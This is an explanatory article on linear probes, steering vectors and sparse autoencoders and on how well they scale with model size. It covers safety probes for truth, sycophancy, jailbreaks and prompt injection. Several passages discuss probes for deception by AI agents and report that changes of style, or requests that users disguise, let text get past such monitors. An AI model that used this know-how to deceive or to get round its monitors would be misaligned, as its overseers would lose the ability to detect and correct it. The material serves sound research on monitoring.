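# Why linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders work on language models, and whether they will keep working as models scale

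## What are linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders?

Linear probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders are tools for examining and controlling a language model through the numbers it computes while producing its output. A linear probe uses those numbers to estimate whether some property holds, such as whether a user's request is harmful. A steering vector is a list of numbers that an operator adds to the model's own while it runs, to change what it writes. A sparse autoencoder breaks the model's numbers down into a few components, which a researcher can then try to name. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) describes probes as a standard tool for monitoring language models in real time, because they add almost no computation to running the model.

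All three tools depend on the linear representation hypothesis, which is roughly the idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of its internal activations.

### Tokens, activations and directions

A language model predicts the next token in a text, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It turns each token into a vector, an ordered list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feedforward network works on each token's vector separately. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so each token has a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer reads from and adds to. The Bau Lab, a university research group, credits this idea in its course notes to Anthropic's *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Layers use the stream to pass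 information along. For example, *Talking Heads*, a study of two language models, found that earlier layers write features into small subspaces of the stream and later layers read them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

An activation, written h, is the vector for one token at one layer. Each activation has 1,600 numbers in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model from OpenAI, and 3,584 in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. Activations change with every token, unlike the model's parameters, which are the numbers learned in training and stay the same whatever text comes in.

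A vector of two numbers is an arrow on a sheet of paper. A vector of 3,584 numbers is an arrow in a space that nobody can picture, but the arithmetic is the same. To measure how far an activation h lies along a direction w, one multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products:

w·h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + …

This dot product is positive when the two arrows point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles (orthogonal), and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions.

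A feature is a property of the input, or of the model's own state, that the model represents. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) calls a representation linear if each feature has its own direction and the activation is the sum of the active features' directions, each multiplied by the feature's strength. This sum is written x₁d₁ + x₂d₂ + …, where x₁ is the strength of the first feature and d₁ is its direction. The paper gives the familiar example of word vectors, where subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector close to "queen". Only the last step, from the feature to the activation, has to be linear. The model may need any amount of nonlinear computation before that, for example to work out from a text whether the speaker is being sarcastic. The directions are not labelled, so researchers have to find them, and linear probes, steering vectors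 and sparse autoencoders differ mainly in how they do this.

### Linear probes

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, attached a simple classifier to each layer of an image-recognition network and trained it to predict the image's class from that layer's activations alone. For a yes-or-no property their classifier reduces to

p = σ(w·h + b), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

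The vector w holds one weight for each number in the activation h, b shifts the threshold, and σ converts the score w·h + b into a probability between 0 and 1. A score of zero gives a probability of one half. The activations that score zero form a flat boundary perpendicular to w, which is why *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) can treat the perpendicular to a boundary between true and false statements as a "truth direction".

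To train a probe, a researcher runs the model on labeled examples, stores the activations, and chooses the w and b that best predict the labels. Alain and Bengio compare their probes to thermometers, since training a probe does not change the model. The fitting problem is also easy, with no local minima for the training to get stuck in.

Wu and Wei's simpler probe is typical of current practice. Its input is the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, at a single layer, and w and b are fitted by logistic regression on between 32 and a million labelled examples. The examples come in pairs that differ only in the words that decide the label. For instance, "Bruce Darnell served in United States Army" is true, and the same sentence with "United States Marine Corps" is false. Wu and Wei measure probe error, which is 1 minus AUROC. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a random positive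 example above a random negative one, so a perfect probe has an error of 0 and random guessing has an error of 0.5.

A linear probe measures how far a property is available in a form that a linear classifier can use, which is different from whether the layer contains the information at all. Alain and Bengio point out that successive layers of their networks can lose information about the image but never gain any. Yet probes did better at deeper layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, the probe's error on held-out images fell from 0.99 at the input to 0.31 at the deepest block they measured. The later layers put the information in a more convenient form, much as displaying a photograph of a lion makes the lion easier to recognize than it is in the file's raw bytes.

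### Steering vectors

Much of the current work on steering began with a simple method. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023), Turner, Thiergart and colleagues ran a model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the activations at one layer, and subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations. They multiplied the difference, called a steering vector, by a chosen strength and added it at that layer while the model processed a different prompt. The model normally continued "I hate you because" with an insult, but with the vector added it continued "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever." In GPT-2 XL, adding a vector for weddings at the best layer raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%.

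One pair of prompts makes for a noisy estimate. The usual method now averages over many examples:

v = μ₊ − μ₋, then h → h + αv.

Here μ₊ is the mean activation over examples that show the property, μ₋ is the mean over examples that do not, and α is the strength, which the operator chooses by trial and error. A negative α steers the model away from the property. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) computed v from hundreds of contrasting pairs and added it at every token after the user's prompt. Other methods intervene at a different place or get the vector from a different source. Inference-Time Intervention shifts the outputs of selected attention heads instead of the whole residual stream, according to *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026). *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) also trains a probe and uses its weights w as the steering vector,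 so the same vector is used both to detect the property and to steer the model.

A steering vector is made from contrasting sets of text. It has the same length as an activation, and adding it to the model's activations changes the output. If the positive examples are also longer than the negative ones, or use a different answer format, the subtraction keeps those differences along with the intended one. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) lists length, syntax, shared wording and task framing among the properties that commonly contaminate steering vectors. Adding more examples reduces the effect of differences that vary at random from pair to pair, but not of a difference that runs through the whole set.

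### Sparse autoencoders

With a probe or a steering vector, the researcher must decide beforehand what to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no such decision, and no labels or contrasts either, only a very large number of activations. It is a small network, separate from the language model under study (the subject model), and it learns to rebuild each activation from a few entries in a large dictionary of vectors. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, set out the two common forms. In the older one, an encoder computes

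z = ReLU(W_enc(h − b_pre) + b_enc)

and a decoder rebuilds the activation as

ĥ = W_dec z + b_pre.

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero and leaves the rest alone. Each of the n entries of z is a latent, and n, the dictionary width, is normally much larger than the length of h. Each column of W_dec is the dictionary vector of one latent. The decoder multiplies every active latent by its vector, adds up the results and adds a learned offset, b_pre. Training adjusts all the weights to minimise

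‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the latents' values, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets how strongly. The second term is needed because a network with a large dictionary and no pressure towards sparsity can reproduce its input without separating anything, as Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*. But the penalty also shrinks the latents that should be active.

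Gao and colleagues therefore prefer a form that fixes the number of active latents directly:

z = TopK(W_enc(h − b_pre)).

TopK keeps the k largest entries and sets the others to zero. The decoder is unchanged, and the loss is now only ‖h − ĥ‖². They used this form to train an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. SAEs this wide often have dead latents, which stop activating altogether. Up to 90% of latents died without countermeasures, compared with 7% in the largest SAE with them.

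An SAE produces a dictionary and, for each activation, a short list of the active latents and their strengths. It does not label the latents, so researchers interpret each one by collecting the passages that activate it most, or by checking which output words its dictionary vector makes more likely. They then propose a description, which may be wrong. Low reconstruction error does not guarantee a sensible dictionary. Gao and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE with k = 1 could reconstruct every activation perfectly by keeping a separate entry for each one, but such a dictionary would be uninformative.

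### An example in two dimensions

Suppose each of a model's activations had only two numbers. The mean activation is (2, 1) over many true statements and (0, 1) over many false ones. The difference of the means is v = (2, 0), so the horizontal axis represents truth and the vertical axis represents something else.

With w = v and b = −2, the probe's boundary lies halfway between the two means. A new activation h = (1.5, 3) scores 2 × 1.5 + 0 × 3 − 2 = +1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the probe classifies the statement as true. Steering with α = −1 subtracts v, which moves h to (−0.5, 3). The score drops to −3 and the probability to about 0.05. The second number is still 3, so steering leaves whatever it represents unchanged. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, did essentially this with Meta's LLaMA-2 models, using one difference of means both to classify statements and to shift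 whether the model labelled them true or false.

For the sparse autoencoder, suppose the dictionary holds three vectors, d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8), and the offset is zero. The original activation (1.5, 3) equals 1.5d₁ + 3d₂, with the third latent at zero. It also equals 1d₂ + 2.5d₃, with the first latent at zero. Both sums are exact and use two latents, so a TopK loss with k = 2 is the same for both. The penalty in the ReLU form is lower for the second sum, because its latents add up to 3.5 rather than 4.5. If only one latent may be active, the best choice is 3.3d₃, which gives (1.98, 2.64) and leaves a squared error of 0.36 out of a squared length of 11.25.

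The sum with the lower sparsity penalty leaves out d₁, the truth direction. A probe along d₁ classifies this activation as true, but an SAE could reconstruct it exactly with no truth latent active. A real SAE learns its dictionary from many activations, which greatly narrows the possible dictionaries but doesn't by itself ensure that the learned one matches the model's own features.

### Superposition, interference and polysemantic units

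Three dictionary vectors in a plane cannot all be at right angles to one another. If the three correspond to features that the model represents, the model is using superposition, which means it stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not quite orthogonal. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in small networks trained on synthetic data. When a network had to store five features in two dimensions and all five were usually active, it represented only the two most important. When each feature was rarely active, the network represented more than two, in directions that were not all orthogonal.

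The extra features cause interference. Suppose only the second feature is active, at strength 3, so the activation is (0, 3). Its dot product with d₃ is 2.4, so anyone using that dot product to measure the third feature would wrongly conclude that it is strongly present. Representing extra features can still be worthwhile because rare features are seldom active at the same time, and a ReLU can filter out the interference from small overlaps.

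A neuron or latent is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated features. Superposition is one explanation of why so many neurons in language models are polysemantic. Shu and colleagues give superposition as the main motivation for sparse autoencoders, which are meant to separate the mixed features.

### Reading, changing and listing

Each tool has a different test of success. A probe works if it correctly predicts a property on new examples. A steering vector works if it changes behaviour in the intended way without making the rest of the output worse. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list what a model represents. This is the most ambitious of the three goals and the hardest to check, because nobody has the true list to compare with.

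A method's success at one job is weak evidence that it will succeed at another. Alain and Bengio put probes on a small digit-recognition network before training it, and its random layers still reduced the probe's error from 8% to 2%. The probe could therefore identify digits accurately even though the network had learned nothing about them.

Marks and Tegmark trained probes on statements about which country a city is in, then used the probe directions to try to make LLaMA-2-13B label false statements about Spanish vocabulary as true. On their scale, 0 means the intervention had no effect and 1 means the model became as confident in the false statements as it is in true ones. The direction from logistic regression scored 0.13 and the difference of means scored 0.77, although the two kinds of probe were about equally accurate at classifying the vocabulary statements. They suggest that if another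 feature overlaps with truth, logistic regression tilts the probe direction w to cancel the interference, which improves classification but moves w away from the direction in which the model stores truth. On the 70-billion-parameter model the gap was much smaller, with scores of 0.55 for logistic regression and 0.58 for the difference of means.

Their results also include the reverse case, a vector that steered the model despite being a poor truth probe overall. This vector was the difference of means between likely and unlikely text, which had nothing to do with truth, yet it scored 0.70 at turning "false" into "true" on the 13-billion-parameter model. This may be entirely because likely and true statements largely coincide in the vocabulary set. Even so, a vector can produce the desired behaviour without representing the concept its maker had in mind.

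### What "scaling" can mean

When we ask whether these tools will keep working as models scale, "scale" can mean several different changes in the model being studied. The most obvious is an increase in the number of parameters. Wu and Wei study this by comparing seven Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters.

A model could also become more efficient and learn more features per parameter. Elhage and colleagues suggest that a network in superposition behaves like a noisy simulation of a much larger, sparser network. If better training lets a model of fixed size simulate an even larger network, more directions have to share the same space. Making a model larger doesn't necessarily crowd its features, because larger models usually also have activation vectors with more dimensions.

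Then there are new training methods and architectures. Developers give most models further training after the initial phase of text prediction, to turn them into assistants or to make them reason at length, and many now build mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only part of the network. Wu and Wei kept both kinds out of their fitted laws, which rest on 20 models that are neither. (They use "scaling" for the number of labels too, and Gao and colleagues use it for the width of the autoencoder, but those are changes to the tool and not to the model.)

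New commercial models usually differ from older ones in several ways at once. If a tool works better or worse on a 2026 model than on a 2023 model, the cause could be size, efficiency or method, and we can't tell which from that comparison. Comparing models of different sizes within one family isolates the effect of size fairly well.

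## How well do linear probes work, and does their error fall as models grow?

Linear probes read many properties of current language models accurately, and they usually read larger models better than smaller ones. The most extensive evidence comes from Wu and Wei, who trained probes on 20 base models (models trained only to predict text, not yet to act as assistants) with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. When the probes had many labels to train on, their error fell as models grew in all 30 combinations of task and model family, on test texts similar to the training texts. But probes can fail badly when the style or setting of the text changes, and one study of deception probes found worse failures in larger models.

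### Six tasks and two kinds of probe

Testing whether probe error falls as models grow requires tasks where the error has room to fall, and many publicly available safety datasets are too easy. On 14 of them, Wu and Wei trained a classifier without a language model, using only which words and word pairs each text contains. Its AUROC was between 0.70 and 1.00 on every dataset. On half of the datasets, a probe trained on only 32 labeled examples reached 0.90 or more, which leaves little room for a larger model to improve.

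They built six new datasets instead, each with at least a million training examples and 36,000 test examples, all in closely matched pairs. The truth task uses 37 kinds of factual statements, from birthplaces to political parties. The sycophancy task turns the same facts into conversations in which the user makes a claim and the assistant agrees, and the probe has to tell whether the claim is false. The policy task pairs the same content with different rules. One exchange about hacking into an ex-partner's account, for example, appears once with a clause on cybercrime, which it violates, and once with a clause on physical harm, which it doesn't.

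The general-harm task pairs a harmful request with a similar harmless one, such as a question about printing twenty-pound notes at home and the same question about stage money. The jailbreak task places these requests inside a longer prompt written to make a model ignore its rules, and the prompt-injection task places them inside a document, e-mail or tool output that an AI agent might read.

The study compares the single-layer, last-token linear probe described earlier with another linear probe, CC++. The CC++ probe is named after *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes an Anthropic system for blocking harmful exchanges. It reads every layer at every token, smooths the scores over neighbouring tokens, and uses the highest smoothed score as the score for the whole text. On Qwen2.5-7B it has 100,352 weights, compared with 3,584 for the last-token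 probe. The last-token probe does better when labels are scarce, but the CC++ probe overtakes it when they are plentiful. On the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the two performed equally well with about 9,100 labels.

### How error depends on model size

With a million labels, a power law describes the error well:

E(N) = A N^(−α)

The predicted error is A × N^(−α), where N is the number of parameters in billions, A is the predicted error at one billion parameters, and α sets how quickly the error falls as N grows. On the truth task, the CC++ probe's error in the Qwen2.5 models fell from 0.18 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.056 at 72 billion. An error of 0.056 means the probe correctly separates a random false statement from a random true one about 94 times in 100. The fitted values are A = 0.15 and α = 0.22, so each doubling of size multiplies the error by 2^(−0.22), or about 0.86. At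 72 billion parameters, the formula gives an error of about 0.059, close to the measured 0.056.

The rate varies by task. In the Qwen2.5 models, each doubling multiplied the error by 0.75 for general harm and sycophancy, and by 0.86 to 0.89 for the other four tasks. The rate also varies by model family. The table shows Wu and Wei's results on the truth task. A lower number means the error fell faster.

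| Model family | Sizes | Error after each doubling, CC++ probe | Error after each doubling, last-token probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8B to 9B | × 0.76 | × 0.72 |
| Gemma-4 | E2B to 31B | × 0.79 | × 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5B to 72B | × 0.86 | × 0.82 |
| OLMo-3 | 7B to 32B | × 0.89 | × 0.82 |
| Ministral-3 | 3B to 14B | × 0.93 | × 0.96 |

Some of these differences may come from the narrow range of model sizes. When Wu and Wei fitted the law to only two neighbouring Qwen2.5 sizes, α ranged from −0.08 to 0.57, and it stabilised only when the largest model was about ten times the size of the smallest. Ministral-3 and OLMo-3 span a factor of about four, and with the CC++ probe their slopes fall within the range found for Qwen2.5 over a similar span. The slopes for Qwen3.5 and Gemma-4 are steeper than those for Qwen2.5 over any comparable span, so that difference is probably real.

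Error at a given size also differs between families. The fitted line for Qwen3.5, which Alibaba released in 2026, puts its 9-billion-parameter model at an error of about 0.055. That is roughly the same as Qwen2.5 at 72 billion parameters, though models can lie up to 0.018 from their family's line. The older Qwen1.5 had a higher last-token error than every other family at a similar size. So across these three generations from one developer, probes had lower error on newer models of the same size, even though newer models are generally more capable at a given size. The comparison doesn't show which change between the generations was responsible.

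Parameter count also grows together with other quantities, such as the length of the activation vector, which rises from 896 numbers in the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 8,192 in the largest. When Wu and Wei predicted the CC++ error of models left out of the fit, vector length worked about as well as parameter count over all six tasks, and somewhat better on truth alone. So we can't tell from their data whether error would fall the same way if a model gained parameters but its activation vector stayed the same length.

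### How many labels a probe needs

Larger models also need fewer labels. Wu and Wei describe the CC++ probe's error with D labels as

E(N, D) = E(N) + (0.5 − E(N)) × B / (B + D√N).

E(N) is the floor, the error that the probe approaches as the number of labels, D, grows. With no labels, the fraction at the end is 1 and the error is 0.5, the same as random guessing. The fraction shrinks towards zero as D grows. The constant B is 3,400 for Qwen2.5 on the truth task. Because D appears only in the product D√N, a model four times as large needs half as many labels to close the same share of the gap between 0.5 and its floor.

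With 1,000 labels, the formula gives an error of about 0.44 for a model with 0.5 billion parameters, barely better than guessing, and about 0.18 for one with 72 billion. The formula is only a rough guide, since the 72-billion-parameter model's measured error had already reached 0.15 at around 790 labels. In separate fits to each model, the number of labels needed to bring the error halfway to its floor fell from about 8,200 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 240 for the largest, though the 7-billion-parameter model needed more than twice as many as the 3-billion-parameter one.

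This fall in error is somewhat surprising, because the probe itself grows with the model. The CC++ probe has about 21,500 weights on the smallest Qwen2.5 model and 655,000 on the largest, and a classifier with more weights ordinarily needs more examples. Something about how the larger models represent the relevant distinction more than offsets the extra weights.

### Predictions for models nobody has probed

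When fitted on the smaller models of a family, the size law predicted the error of the next size to within 0.02 in 72% of cases, compared with 54% for a straight line through the two largest models in the fit. Assuming no change also works fairly well, because neighbouring sizes have similar errors. The median relative error was 26% under that assumption and 19% under the law. The law's advantage is clearer over a longer jump. When Wu and Wei used the three smallest Qwen2.5 models to predict the errors of the 32- and 72-billion-parameter ones, the law was within 0.02 in 68% of cases, compared with 23% for the assumption of no change.

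For a model with 1,000 billion parameters, the Qwen2.5 fit gives a truth error of 0.15 × 1,000^(−0.22), or about 0.033. This extrapolates to 14 times the size of the largest model in the study. The constants for Qwen3.5 give about 0.008 and those for Ministral-3 about 0.052, but these two families stop at 9 and 14 billion parameters. The law has no lower limit, so it predicts that the error will approach zero as models grow. That can't be right for a task with some wrong labels. The policy task probably has some, because its labels come from a mixture of human votes, listed categories and judgements by language models.

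Another limit is that these results come mostly from base models rather than deployed assistants. Wu and Wei tested the last-token probe on the assistant versions of all seven Qwen2.5 models, but only on the truth task. The probe's error on each assistant version was 0.60 to 0.87 times its error on the matching base model, and it fell with model size at a similar rate.

### Does the model know more, or is it easier to read?

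The error could fall because larger models more often work out whether a statement is true, or because they represent the result in a form that a linear probe can read more easily. A probe can't tell whether a statement is true if the model never learned the relevant fact, so the first reason must explain some of the improvement on the truth task.

The sycophancy task partly separates the two, because it keeps only facts that the smallest Qwen2.5 assistant judged correctly, answering yes to the true version and no to the false one. The error still fell as models grew, and faster than on the truth task. But the filter is loose, so the small model may have guessed some of the remaining facts. A model answering at random would pass one pair in four, and about 72,000 of some 576,000 pairs passed, or one in eight.

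A more direct test of linearity replaces the linear probe with a small neural network, which can learn curved boundaries. If much of the information about truth were present only in a nonlinear form, the network should recover some of it. Across 13 base models, with a million labels, Wu and Wei's largest network changed the AUROC by −0.001 on average, effectively zero. They tested only one task, using one token at one layer, but in that setting the linear probe seems to miss little that a modest nonlinear probe would detect.

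### Other studies of size

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether 25 models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. Their probe was the difference between the mean activations for the two kinds of sentence. They computed it on example sentences from linguistics papers and a textbook, then tested it on 67 datasets from a separate benchmark, each covering a different grammatical contrast. A probe succeeded on a dataset if it beat probes made from shuffled labels by at least five percentage points. The success rate rose from 13.4% of the datasets for the smallest model to 94.0% for Qwen3-14B. This agrees with the results for safety probes, but comes from a simpler method and a different subject.

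In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) found that probes did much better on models with 1 billion parameters than on smaller ones, but improved little beyond that size. They gave models a list that assigned a task to each of several names, followed by some distracting text and a question about one of the names. The probe had to identify that name's task from the model's activations. In the Pythia family, probes on the models with 160 and 410 million parameters ended near the level of a random choice from the list, while those on the models with 1, 1.4 and 6.9 billion parameters ended between 0.65 and 0.71. This plateau is based on only three models, and some of it could come from the choice of layer, because the probes read a fixed middle layer, while Wu and Wei found that the best layer for the truth task was between 64% and 80% of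 the way through the network.

Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found much slower gains. They trained probes on 60 models to predict how hard a problem is, and scored each probe by the correlation between predicted and actual difficulty rank, where 1 is perfect. The best scores were 0.88 for competition mathematics and 0.81 for programming contests, where the difficulty ratings were based on human results. The best score for school-level word problems, where the ratings came from the success rates of other language models, was only 0.58.

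Lugoloobi and Russell fitted the same kind of power law to the distance from a perfect score. The exponents were 0.045 for competition mathematics, 0.066 for programming and 0.020 for the word problems, so doubling model size removes about 3%, 4.5% and 1.4% of the remaining distance. In the Qwen2.5 truth results, doubling removes 14%. These percentages aren't directly comparable because the measures differ. Lugoloobi and Russell also pooled models from many families, which hides much of the trend within each family. Their fit is loose, with size explaining 40% of the variation for competition mathematics and 12% for the word problems. They suggest that models represent how hard a problem is for people better than how hard it is for other models. This is plausible, but the two kinds of rating cover different sets of problems, and the ratings based on language models may be noisier.

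These studies provide fairly strong evidence for the direction of the trend in models of up to 72 billion parameters. The rate is much less certain because it depends on the property, the labels and the model family.

### Why a high score can mislead

A linear classifier has a lot of freedom in a space with many dimensions. Suppose an activation has d numbers and there are d training examples, with labels y₁, …, y_d that are each +1 or −1. To fit them all, the probe needs weights w with

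w·h₁ = y₁, w·h₂ = y₂, …, w·h_d = y_d.

This is a set of d equations in d unknowns, which has a solution for any labels as long as the activations are linearly independent. A last-token probe on Qwen2.5-7B could therefore fit random labels perfectly on about 3,584 examples. Training accuracy is uninformative in this situation, which is common. Lugoloobi and Russell had 500 problems per dataset, far fewer than the number of activation dimensions in most of their models, so their evidence comes entirely from held-out problems.

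Held-out examples guard against this kind of memorising, but a probe can still do well on them for the wrong reason. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model represents parts of speech. Most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe could recognise each word and memorise its usual tag, and it would then do well on new sentences too. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a check. They gave every word a random tag, kept it fixed across all sentences, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. No language model could have learned these tags, so any success must come from the probe's own ability to memorise. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

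selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

On part-of-speech tagging, Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks of similar accuracy. This is one of the main arguments for keeping probes linear.

Selectivity can be misleading too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a method that extracts linguistic information by prompting the model. The method scored about 94% on real parts of speech and 74% on the control task, in which each word has a fixed random tag. By this measure it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper's explanation is that activations contain the identity of the word, which alone determines the random tag, so a method that is good at extracting information from activations will also do well on the control task.

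Recent studies control for the specific shortcuts a probe might take. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained 50 probes to predict whether an activation from a model's written reasoning would lead to the right answer when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could score well from position alone. The control shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which kept the position cue but removed all other information about the label. All 50 probes beat their controls, by an average AUROC of 0.284 on one model and 0.263 on the other. Li and Kim similarly checked whether their probes were detecting unlikely sentences instead of ungrammatical ones. They refitted the probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, and no model's accuracy fell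 by more than about three percentage points.

Wu and Wei ran no control tasks. Their paired examples partly serve the same purpose, since both members of a pair share almost all their words, but a few cues remain. For two kinds of statement in the truth test set, spelling helps reveal the answer. For example, Genichi Kawakami's given name is "Gen'ichi" in the true version and "Angelo" in the false one. A classifier reading single statements reached an AUROC of 0.85 on the given-name statements. Such cues can inflate the scores, but they don't readily explain why the scores improve with model size, unless spelling is also easier to read from larger models.

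A good score also doesn't show that the model uses the property. Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the final version of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model answered wrongly in 272 of 400 trials, and the probe identified the right answer in 225 of those 272. The model's scores for the answers it didn't choose may carry the same information, so this result doesn't show that the information was lost before the output. In a separate test on new prompts, a decoder trained on those output scores did about as well on the model's errors as one trained on the final activations.

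### New topics, styles and settings

The truth and sycophancy results include a modest test of generalisation, because the test statements express relations that don't occur in the training set. The jailbreak and prompt-injection tests are easier, because only the requests are new and the surrounding text comes from the same pool of templates as in training. Li and Kim's probes also generalised well. When they fitted a probe to one grammatical contrast and tested it on others, excluding the tests on related contrasts lowered the success rate by only about two percentage points on average.

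Deception has been harder to detect. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) trained probes to separate honest from deceptive states in Google's Gemma 3 models, from 1 to 27 billion parameters. The probes were nearly perfect on clean test data at every model size. The study then changed the style of the texts in eight ways. These changes hurt the probes more in larger models, and at 27 billion parameters, probes trained in the standard way did no better than guessing.

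This result is consistent with the scaling laws. A larger model can make examples like those in the training set easier to separate, but it can also have more features unrelated to deception that separate them. If all the training texts share one style, the probe can rely on a feature that works only in that style. The recovery after training on varied texts shows that the 27-billion-parameter model represented the distinction linearly and that the original probe had learned the wrong direction.

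*Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) supports this reading. It trained probes on Llama-3.1-8B using one of four deception datasets, including role-play and a simulated insider-trading case, and tested them on the others. The 100 directions along which the training activations vary most contained enough information to separate honest from deceptive responses in every other dataset. Training a probe that transfers requires finding the right combination of those directions, and the training set alone may not be enough to find it.

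*Rift* (2026) reports better transfer. Models from different families have activation vectors of different lengths, so it describes each activation by its similarity to a shared set of 48 reference points. A deception probe trained on these similarities in a Qwen model also detected deception in Phi-3 and SmolLM2, two families of small models, and it transferred to other ways of eliciting a lie and to other languages. In the language tests, the study also padded the honest prompts to the length of the lying ones to check that the probe wasn't just measuring prompt length. Both findings can be true if deception has a common direction that only some training sets isolate. Until developers can tell in advance which sets do, they have to test a deception probe in the setting where it will run.

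Long contexts are a more practical difficulty. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes training on long inputs as a hard engineering problem, even for a team with Google's infrastructure. One common probe design averages over all the tokens, which can easily hide a harmful passage of a few dozen tokens in a text of many thousands. A new design called MultiMax generalised better to long contexts than an averaging probe, though the averaging probe in that comparison was a small neural network, not a linear classifier.

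### Probes in deployed systems

Developers use probes mainly because the alternative, a separate language model that reads the conversation and blocks harmful exchanges, is expensive. Anthropic guarded Claude with such models in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025). They added 23.7% to the cost of running Claude and raised the share of refused requests by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 real conversations. A probe adds almost nothing to the cost because it reuses activations that the model has already computed.

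The later Anthropic system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* includes a linear probe on all layers of Claude Sonnet 4. For their comparisons, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues set the threshold so that the system refused 0.1% of requests in WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. They found that a probe and an external classifier tend to share fewer mistakes than two external classifiers do. Combining a probe with an external classifier therefore catches more than either alone, and uses less compute than running the external classifier on all traffic.

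Google's best probes for Gemini performed about as well as classifiers built on Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, at a small fraction of the cost. In a combined system, the probe handles the clear cases and passes the rest, less than 10% of the traffic, to a language model. This system missed fewer harmful inputs than the language model alone. Google DeepMind drew on this work for probes it has deployed to detect attempts to use Gemini for cyberattacks. But people who deliberately disguise their requests can get past a probe more often than its ordinary error rate suggests.

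Such systems need very low false alarm rates, and a good AUROC doesn't guarantee good detection at those rates. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deceptive behaviour by AI agents, ran transcripts of Gemini agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and probed its activations for signs that the agent had falsified something. The AUROC was 0.979, so the probe error was 0.021, lower than any error Qwen2.5 reached on the truth task. With the threshold set to flag 2% of neutral turns by mistake, the probe caught 56.8% of the falsified transcripts. At 1% it caught only 18.9%, and would still raise 1,000 false alarms per 100,000 neutral turns.

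Wu and Wei also fitted their laws to this stricter measure, the share of positive examples that a probe misses when it may wrongly flag only 1% or 0.1% of the negative ones. The fits were about as close as before. A developer can therefore forecast the miss rate from smaller models, just like the average error, but has to measure it separately because a low value of one doesn't imply a low value of the other.

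## How reliable are steering vectors, and does model size change that?

Steering vectors often move a model's average behaviour in the intended direction, but they are unreliable on individual inputs. In one set of tests, steering moved the model's behaviour the wrong way on 29% to 43% of inputs. Strong steering also damages the rest of the output, and an ordinary instruction in the prompt usually works better. Nobody yet knows whether larger models are harder to steer, because the few studies that compare sizes have conflicting results.

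### Why adding a vector changes the output

Suppose a later part of the model responds to an activation h through the dot product u·h, where u is the direction that this part reads. Adding αv changes the result to

u·(h + αv) = u·h + α(u·v).

The reading shifts by α(u·v), whatever the value of h. With α = 10 and u·v = 0.3, the shift is 3. If the reading is a token's logit, the score that the model converts into a probability, then adding 3 multiplies that token's odds by e³, or about 20. This would raise a token's chance of coming next from 2% to about 29%.

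The same vector also has side effects on parts of the model that have nothing to do with the target. If the direction for an unrelated token overlaps with v by 0.05, that token's logit rises by 0.5, which multiplies its odds by about 1.65 if the other logits stay fixed. Avoiding all side effects would require v to be at right angles to every direction the model reads for other purposes, which superposition generally rules out.

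The formula is only a first-order approximation, because many nonlinear layers lie between the steered activation and the output. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) tested a simple version of it by applying the model's final normalisation and output matrix directly to the steering vector. Across three models, the target word's resulting score correlated at 0.73 to 0.84 with how much steering raised that word's probability. The linear account therefore explains a good deal of steering's effect, at least for questions with one-word answers.

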